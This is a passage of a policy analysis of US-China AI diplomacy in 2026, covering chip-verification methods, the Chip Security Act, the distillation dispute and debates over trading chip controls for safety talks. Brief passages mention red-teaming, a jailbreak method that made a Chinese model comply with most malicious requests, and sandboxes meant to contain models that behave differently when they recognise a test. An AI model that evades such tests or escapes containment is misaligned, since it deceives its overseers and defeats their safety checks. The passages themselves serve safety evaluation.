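One possible solution is to limit the connections between chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's parameters, which for a trillion-parameter model means exchanging terabytes of data. Running a finished model, called inference, requires fast connections only among the few chips that hold each copy. A data centre with slow connections between these small groups could therefore serve users but would struggle to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach as promising and probably possible with existing technology. However, developers are getting better at training over slow connections, and better algorithms let them build strong models with fewer chips. Many developers also train a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding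 its successes, and much of that work is inference, which the slow connections would still allow.

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The operator would keep its training data and save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would choose a short stretch at random, run it again on a small cluster of chips that both governments trust, and compare the results. They would also use power meters to estimate how much work the whole data centre had done, and check whether the declared jobs accounted for it. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, and an operator could design its code and data to pass the test. The two countries would also need to build clusters they both trust and keep companies' models secret throughout.

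Baker and colleagues describe two other technical sources of evidence, which are security features built into the chips and devices attached to the cables between chips to tap their traffic. In 2025 they judged that, until research advanced substantially, a determined state could probably get around all of these methods. But they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which suggests that governments could eventually verify a training limit if they funded the research.

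On-site inspectors can settle some doubts that remote checks leave by reading serial numbers, comparing them with the inventory and testing whether the servers work. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Live video costs less than a visit, but AI can now fake the footage. Avellar and Grunewald also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because its inspections concentrated on individual facilities. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors visited only the data centres on the list.

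If given access, inspectors could already confirm that known data centres hold the chips their owners declare, but they couldn't reliably rule out a forbidden training run on those chips. A limit on how many advanced chips each country may operate would therefore be easier to check than a limit on training. But it would closely resemble an export control, and negotiators would again be arguing about who may have computing power.

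### The Chip Security Act and the H20

American lawmakers want to use location checks for export controls long before any AI agreement needs them. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips. The department can choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes the sensible objection that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

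The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but its work on location checks for Blackwell makes Foster's account credible.

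By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The text includes the Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. They attribute the measures' momentum to reports of an affair between Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

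Chinese officials had reacted to the idea of tracking chips much earlier, on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that the chip did and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

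The summons was convenient for Beijing, which was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. But the concern had some basis, since members of Congress had openly proposed putting tracking functions into American chips two months earlier. A fact sheet from supporters of the Chip Security Act, *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. A later law could add such a requirement, and Foster plans to propose something close to it in 2027. Under his plan, an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate, and a check would confirm the licence before the chip could connect.

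Avellar and Grunewald hope that checks developed for export controls will later help to monitor AI agreements. They are probably right about the engineering, but early use for enforcement could do political damage, because China would first encounter the technology as a way for the United States to catch Chinese buyers. If the Act takes effect, it would also apply to licensed H200 exports, which would give Beijing another reason to keep those chips out. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen want an independent organisation to run the landmarks, but BIS would certify it, so Chinese officials would still see an American enforcement system.

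Under a mutual limit, China would also need evidence about data centres in Virginia and Texas, and it would have little reason to believe reports from chips that an American company designed. American companies wouldn't want a Chinese device next to the weights of their best models. An inspection device would therefore need a design that engineers from both countries could examine, and preferably either side could choose copies at random and take them apart.

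Some designs would reveal less than the current American proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in an allowed area. That could reassure a buyer who fears the United States is mapping its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring devices outside the chip that both sides have vetted. Operators could add some of these devices to existing hardware. China might accept them more easily than a function inside an Nvidia chip, but they would still have to be built and tested against people trying to defeat them.

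### Agreements that need no chip data

The most useful agreements now under discussion need none of this technology. For example, American and Chinese officials can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without knowing how many chips its developer owns.

American researchers could also share test methods with Chinese researchers, such as a procedure for measuring whether a model helps people make biological weapons, while leaving out the dangerous answers. Chinese researchers could try the procedure on their own models and judge whether it works. The United States can test many Chinese models without asking, because their developers publish the weights. China can't do the same with the strongest American models, so it would have to rely more on what the Americans chose to share.

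The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on chip data either, but the reason is less encouraging, since chip inspections wouldn't make the promise any easier to verify. An inspector could count every chip in a military data centre and still not know whether a general or a program makes the final decision.

| Agreement | What each side would want to check | Chip data needed |
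|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI incidents | Whether the warning is accurate | None |
| Sharing test methods | Whether the methods work | None |
| Human control of weapons decisions | How military orders are given | None that would help |
| Required tests before release | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether any model escaped testing | Records of large training runs and major deployments |
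| Limit on the size of training runs | Whether anyone exceeded it, openly or secretly | Number, location and use of chips in large data centres |
| Pause in frontier development | Whether any frontier training continues | The same, with a thorough search for hidden sites |

Two governments can share a test without inspecting anything, but they would need inspections to verify a rule that every frontier model must pass it before release. Baker and colleagues use a rule of this kind as an example. Inspectors would need records from the chips to confirm that a company tested the same model it released, and that it wasn't running another, untested model on a large scale. The SI Dialogue could therefore begin with test methods, as Bessent suggested, and run into the chip dispute once officials asked whether the other side was really using them.

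Without chip data, governments could still get some assurance about testing from published results, interviews and protected whistleblowers. That may be enough for a modest rule, but probably not for one that would make a company lose its lead.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models. In distillation, they put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on its answers. The student can acquire particular skills with much less computing power than the teacher's developers needed to create them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.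 Training the student still requires chips, and the student can't do everything the teacher can.

Distillation is generally legal, and developers everywhere use it. The dispute is about access. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems, and American companies also limit where customers can use their services. On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of getting around such limits on a large scale. The three American security agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

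Large-scale distillation very likely took place, since Chinese researchers have described it in their own papers, but it is much less certain that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 17 trillion in the earlier training example, although developers often use such answers late in training, where a small amount can matter. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

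MOFCOM rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by companies around the world and accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats distillation itself as theft, but it doesn't address the complaint about access, because Chinese developers generally publish their weights for others to use, while the American companies had tried to keep these customers out.

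Chips and distillation are partly substitutes, so the dispute over distillation affects the chip channel even when nobody mentions exports. If a developer can get a good answer from an American model once and reuse it in training, chip restrictions hold the developer back less, which gives American officials a reason to restrict access to models too. According to a Financial Times report that Chen and Li cite, the administration had already used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Distillation also weakens a limit on training in an AI agreement, because a model trained on another model's answers could gain dangerous skills while staying below the limit.

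The dispute could also make cooperation on safety harder. The three agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher testing an American model for dangerous behaviour might also send thousands of unusual questions, so couldn't be sure the answers were genuine. Military use adds to American suspicion. Reuters found evidence in more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that military researchers had trained defence systems on the output of American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

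Neither government has settled where to discuss this. US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026) carries the full statement of 9 September, in which MOFCOM's spokesperson accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures, but also pointed to the planned AI dialogue and offered constructive, professional discussions. If the United States accepts that offer, the two governments will be arguing about who may have advanced AI in the same channel they set up to discuss its dangers, even if chips never appear on the agenda.

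## Three positions: keep them apart, trade one for the other, or tighten controls first

Many of the American specialists who wrote about the AI dialogue in 2026 wanted to keep chips off its agenda. They disagreed more about what Washington should do with its chip controls in the meantime. Some would leave the controls to other officials and talks. Others would tighten them first because they expect China to make serious commitments only once it has fallen further behind. A smaller group would loosen the controls in return for a safety pact.

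### Keep them apart

On the eve of the Beijing summit, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposed a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Scott Singer, who runs Track 2 dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, would have the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so its developers can fix it. They would not share the prompts that get sensitive data out of models, or specialist knowledge of biology. He rejects "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He thinks new talks could go better than those in Geneva because China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled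 his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander want safety talks to be an exchange of technical knowledge rather than a negotiation, and they would leave export controls to separate talks. They also say the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for example by offering more powerful chips in exchange for Chinese limits on open-source models.

The best argument against trading relief on chips for cooperation on safety comes from Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks AI safety takes sustained effort, which a government won't make as a half-hearted concession to another country. If relief on chips is all that Chinese officials want, he would walk away. A laboratory that tests a model reluctantly can easily miss a dangerous ability, whereas a country's reluctance to buy soybeans doesn't affect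 the soybeans it buys.

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and they exchange methods along the way. He would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Weighing safety against capability in this way helps to sort topics, although nobody can measure either that precisely. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to build sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) that a model can't escape, and comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither topic would do much to help a rival build a stronger model.

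An obvious objection is that China has little reason to give the United States what it wants without getting something in return. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that Chinese AI policy responds mainly to fear of falling further behind, and much less to fear of terrorists with dangerous models. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, cites China's complaints in Geneva about chip controls as evidence.

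Sheehan and Singer would answer that China faces the risks too, since a model that can break into American banks can also break into Chinese ones. Even Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who would consider trading chips for safety, told The Wire China in May 2026 that Chinese companies with a model like Mythos would quite likely restrict it to protect China's own networks. In September, China accepted an incident channel even though the American side had kept chip controls out of the talks.

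But China's self-interest may not lead it to prevent harm abroad. Mallaby imagines that China might restrict a powerful hacking model at home but still let a company publish the weights for foreigners to download, and might perhaps even welcome the disruption of Western networks. Parallel action would then fail to prevent the danger that Bessent gave as the reason for the talks. Sheehan accepts that his approach could be insufficient and says governments would then have to adapt quickly.

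### Trade chips for safety

Mallaby supported the American chip controls in January 2023 but changed his mind in 2026, partly because of an eight-day book tour of China. He had about 30 conversations on AI there, and people kept raising safety without being asked. As Mallaby admits, this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up. He claims only that Washington has exaggerated China's indifference to AI safety.

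His case for a trade does not depend on the trip. He says the controls have slowed China but left it only about six months behind, so Chinese companies will soon have models as strong as Mythos. If they publish the weights, criminals and terrorists will use them, and nobody will be able to take them back. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, but they could not have done so if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

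Since only China can stop Chinese companies from publishing such models, Mallaby calls loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact "a trade worth considering". He wouldn't loosen them before getting the pact. Under the pact, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop dangerous ones from being released openly. He expects other countries to go along because none has all the technology needed to develop advanced AI on its own.

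The usual objection to trading chip controls for AI commitments is that chips can't be taken back, while China could break its promises without being detected. McGuire calls any agreement "impossible to verify". In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Andrew Harding (2026) urges Trump to reject any deal that weakens controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. Harding doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would change what China does.

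How serious this is depends on what is promised. A ban on publishing powerful models would be unusually easy to monitor, because any violation would be public and American testers could download the model the same day. The two governments could still disagree about whether the ban covered that model, and it would be too late to withdraw it. But the United States would know about the release and could stop supplying chips. A promise to review every model before release would be much harder to check without records from the chips.

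The United States could also make its own concession easier to reverse by renting out computing power instead of selling chips. In a debate with Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire acknowledged that the United States would have more control over Chinese developers if they did all their work on American cloud services, because it could cut off their access. Mallaby asked how anyone would find the accounts that Chinese developers had opened under false names. Licensing this access would remove most of the reason for using false names, but companies would keep any models they had already trained.

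China might not want such an offer. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it considers unstable or insecure. Rented computing power fits that description because Washington could cut it off at any time.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, has put a different objection to Mallaby, who compares his pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments can tell a nuclear weapon from a civilian reactor, but the harmful and harmless uses of AI overlap, so it is hard to define what a treaty should forbid. Mallaby's system of reviews would not avoid this problem, because reviewers in both countries would have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish.

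Mallaby's argument also has an internal problem. If the controls have done little to hold China back, China gains little when they are lifted and has no reason to concede much in return. The trade works only if the controls hurt China more than they help the United States. This is possible, since they have disrupted some of China's most important companies. Removing them would also have political value, because Mallaby thinks China reasonably sees them as "an act of aggression".

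Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest, though, that offering the chips now available would get little from China in return. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) shares Mallaby's doubt that hardware controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI, but does not rate them highly as a bargaining tool.

To interest Beijing, Washington would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or the machines that make advanced chips. Trading the machines for a promise would be particularly risky, because China could keep making its own chips with them long after the promise had failed.

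### Tighten controls first

McGuire agrees with Singer that official talks should cover safety and leave out export controls. But he would combine the talks with "maximum pressure", which means cutting off as much of China's access to American AI technology as possible. He expects no useful agreement while China believes it can catch up, and he considers three ways to make one possible. The United States could loosen its controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, or widen its lead, which is the option he prefers.

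McGuire argues that if China fell far behind in AI and expected to fall further, its leaders would fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own systems in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. They would also be more likely to comply, because they would expect superior American systems to catch them cheating.

In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, he sets out what this would require. The United States would stop all sales of AI chips to China, including the H200, and require licences for large orders anywhere in the world. It would also block Chinese access over the internet to chips and American models, and stop sales of machines that can make advanced chips, including foreign machines that rely on American technology. He put China's lag at seven months in that article and at eight months shortly before the Beijing summit. With much tighter controls,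 he thinks the lag could reach 18 to 24 months.

A longer American lead would help even if China never negotiated. After an American company builds a model that can find unknown software flaws, banks, hospitals and power companies would have more time to repair their systems before China builds a similar one. This is the most persuasive part of McGuire's case because it doesn't depend on guessing how Chinese leaders would react.

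On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic made a related argument in *2028* (2026). It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against smuggled chips, remote access and distillation. In a close race, it says, developers would be under more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

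Anthropic supports its worry about Chinese developers with evidence on safety testing. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI labs had published any safety test results. When testers at CAISI, the US government's model-testing office, used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

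Bessent agrees that a lead helps in negotiations. Domino Theory reports that during the summit he told CNBC he doubted the two countries "would be having the same discussions if they [the Chinese] were this far ahead". But he didn't say how much of the lead came from export controls, and his administration had approved H200 sales. His remark supports McGuire's view of leverage but not tighter controls.

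Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and in its paper it asks for penalties for distillation and official help in promoting American AI abroad. It hopes for a future in which Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Fewer chips for China could also leave more for American developers, who are short of them. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that advising Washington on how to contain China was not the company's job, and pointed to its recruitment of geopolitical analysts on salaries of up to $295,000. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and McGuire, who has no model to sell, reaches much the same conclusion.

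The claim that a lead makes developers more careful is the weakest of these claims. If China fell two years behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another. A lead over China would give them time for safety only if they chose to use it that way, or if the US government slowed all of them at once. Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding also doubts that a large American lead produces safer results. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when AI developers keep their progress private, an extra competitor makes the race less safe if capability matters little to the outcome, but safer if it matters a lot. Mallaby goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, suggesting that somewhat stronger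 Chinese AI "might be even a stabilizing thing". He notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them.

Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, complaining that Anthropic doesn't explain how closer cooperation on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder. A Chinese official who shared test results with Americans would be helping people who say openly that they want to keep China behind. Ding adds that tighter controls could be especially damaging if a later agreement relied on checks built into chips. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, but wants their supporters to admit the drawbacks.

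McGuire replies that the United States kept all its technology out of the Soviet nuclear programme and still shared devices that prevent unauthorised launches. The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. China agreed to the AI dialogue less than three weeks after three American agencies accused its leading developers of industrial-scale distillation, so harsh public language did not prevent talks. But by then the administration had approved H200 sales and held back new blacklistings for months, which is far from maximum pressure. November's remote-access rule came closer to what McGuire wants.

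Timing is another problem. Harding cites analysts who think China's AI industry could overcome its shortage of computing power within 24 to 36 months. Tighter controls would take time to work because Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already own. McGuire himself said on the podcast that halting chip sales would take a few years to have its effect. If these estimates are right, the American lead might be widest only shortly before Chinese factories began to reduce it, leaving American negotiators little time to use it.

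### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

The arguments for offering China looser chip controls in exchange for safety cooperation, and for pressuring it with tighter controls first, both rest on the assumption that Beijing wants relief on chips before it will do much on AI safety. Chinese public statements give only limited support for this assumption.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, called for official AI talks to resume. The following month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". None of the three asked for chips in return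 in these remarks, as reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But all three were addressing foreign audiences, and an official who wanted a concession would not necessarily ask for it at a conference.

Scholars at Chinese institutions took similar positions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and, much like Singer, preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a working system for governing AI.

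Chinese writers are more insistent that the talks must not become a pretext for restricting technology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a September column in the Jewish World Review. These warnings set a kind of condition on how the United States uses the AI channel. China could discuss safety while the existing chip controls stayed in place, but object if American officials used the discussions to justify new ones.

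In an article on the May summit, three research assistants at Fudan University came closest to linking the two subjects. They called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both governments' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They also rejected the American terms for the H200, saying that China would not accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. They wrote that sending the chips through the United States for testing had increased Chinese fears of tampering. But they didn't suggest that safety work should wait, and they wanted the dialogue to continue during what they expected to be gradual consultations on chips.

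Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls in Geneva in 2024, but in September 2026 their government agreed to a dialogue without any public promise on chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the near-absence of chips from the May summit partly to China's "reduced urgency" as it builds up its own industry. So far, China has not made relief from the controls a condition for talking, so the United States doesn't seem to need to offer concessions on chips to get a dialogue or an incident line. It might need to for a more demanding commitment, such as a ban on publishing powerful models. Neither government has publicly proposed such a ban, so nobody knows what China would want in return.

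### How large a lead the controls produce

Mallaby and McGuire base their arguments on the size of the American lead and how much of it is due to the controls. Mallaby thinks the controls have achieved too little to justify keeping them no matter what the United States gives up by doing so, while McGuire thinks they have achieved a good deal and could achieve much more.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that the gap shrank while the United States steadily tightened its controls. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, compares scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

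| Date | Source | How far Chinese models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 15 per cent on benchmark scores |
| March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index, cited by Fudan University | 2.7 per cent on Arena |
| Spring 2026 | McGuire | Seven to eight months |
| May 2026 | Mallaby | Six months |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 9 per cent on benchmark scores |
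| 2026 | Asia Society | Two to three months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 per cent on benchmark scores |

These figures measure different things. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so a model can rank high there and still do poorly on long programming tasks. Percentages can also mislead near the top of a scale. A model that scores 97 out of 100 is only three points ahead of one that scores 94, but it makes half as many mistakes. American companies have also kept some of their strongest models from the public, so comparisons of public models probably understate the lead. It is clearer that the lead is shrinking than how large it is, since Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15 per cent to 3 within a year.

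That doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up completely. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese labs call a shortage of computing power one of their main constraints, and they have little reason to invent this. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's, and he expects it to be 17 times as good in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

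Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and nothing else differs between the two countries, a rough calculation puts China about 21 months behind, the time it takes to grow elevenfold at that rate. This is within the range that Anthropic and McGuire hope for. A lag of eight months corresponds to only about a 2.5-fold disadvantage in computing power.

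Chinese developers are therefore closer to the frontier than China's own chip production would suggest. Imported, smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference, distillation another part, and good engineering the rest. Tighter controls could reduce the supply of foreign chips, and restrictions on access to American models might reduce distillation. Neither measure would do much to limit engineering skill, and a developer with fewer chips can still concentrate them on one large training run. Nobody knows how much each factor contributes, so a forecast of 18 to 24 months is a best case for a policy that no American government has managed to enforce. The policy would also need cooperation from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the chipmaking equipment.

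The sources also disagree about how much a lead of a given number of months matters. Anthropic expects a lead to grow on its own as AI does more of the work of building better AI, and believes armed forces could start using new abilities within weeks. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* weighs the advantage from chip controls against drawbacks such as lost influence in world markets, which matter more if progress is slower. Mallaby argues that a country three to six months behind can compensate by adopting AI faster in its companies and armed forces. McGuire accepts this for a short lag but not for one of 18 to 24 months.

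The size of the gap between American and Chinese models matters little for an incident line but a great deal for a pact on open models. If the gap has fallen to a few months, Chinese companies could soon publish models that are very good at breaking into computers. That would make the pact more urgent, but also harder to obtain in exchange for relief from chip controls.

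## Earlier attempts to keep cooperation apart from rivalry

American governments have tried before to work with a rival on a shared danger while opposing it on nearly everything else. Their experience with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and with China since 2021 suggests that talks on a shared danger usually survive disputes about technology. Clashes over territory and war have stopped such talks, and the damage has lasted longest where one government had little interest in them to begin with.

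### Climate talks with China

A week after President Biden took office in January 2021, a reporter asked his climate envoy, John Kerry, how he would win China over despite the two countries' other disputes. Kerry promised that issues such as stolen intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate" (White House, 2021). He called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize". China produced about 30 per cent of the world's emissions and the United States about 15 per cent.

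Kerry was reassuring Americans that he wouldn't make concessions on other issues in exchange for Chinese climate action. To Beijing, the same promise meant that the United States wanted China's help and offered nothing in return. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian rejected the idea of separating climate from other issues, saying that cooperation in particular fields was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021).

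The talks went ahead anyway. In July, Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told American lawmakers that the talks had so far avoided sensitive subjects, such as reports of forced labour in the making of Chinese solar panels. He said climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out" (CNN, 2021).

On 1 September Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Kerry that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. The Americans wanted climate to be an oasis, he said, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. According to the ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he also asked the United States to respond to China's "two lists" and "three bottom lines". One bottom line was that Washington must not obstruct China's development, and Wang had explained a few weeks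 earlier that technology restrictions counted as obstruction. Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*).

For eleven months Wang's warning had little visible effect. In November 2021 the two countries announced at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that they would work together to cut emissions. Then, on 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan. Three days later China announced eight countermeasures, set out in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, illegal immigration and several kinds of crime. None of the eight measures affected trade. Chinese officials had picked activities that Americans valued and that China could give up with little harm to itself.

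The break in the climate talks lasted just over three months. Kerry and his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, met informally at the next UN summit, in Egypt, without agendas, notes or decisions. Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks* reports that they needed a signal from their presidents to go further. Biden and Xi gave it in Bali on 14 November, and that week Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks had restarted. In remarks published by Tsinghua University, Yvo de Boer, a former head of the UN's climate secretariat, credits the envoys' close personal relationship with keeping the dialogue going.

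During those three months the United States also imposed its first sweeping chip controls, in October 2022. China returned to the climate talks about five weeks later, while disputes over trade and technology remained unresolved, as S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) noted. Wang had made climate cooperation depend partly on an end to technology restrictions, yet his government resumed it just after the United States had made them much tighter. Of these episodes, this comes closest to a direct test of whether chip controls stop cooperation on another danger. Cooperation resumed despite the controls, although Xi may have had other reasons to want a calm meeting in Bali.

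The military talks took much longer to resume after the same shock. China agreed to reopen them only at Woodside in November 2023, about fifteen months later. Refusing them was a more fitting protest because they bore directly on a possible war over Taiwan. The balloon crisis of February 2023 also made it harder to resume them quickly.

The suspension harmed climate diplomacy more than climate policy. Eleven days after China broke off the talks, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. This was the kind of parallel action that Sheehan recommends for AI safety. A change of president did more damage than the dispute over Taiwan had. Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. When Kerry was asked in 2021 how other countries could trust American promises after Trump's first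 withdrawal, he had predicted that private investment would make progress impossible for any later politician to undo.

### Nuclear talks with China

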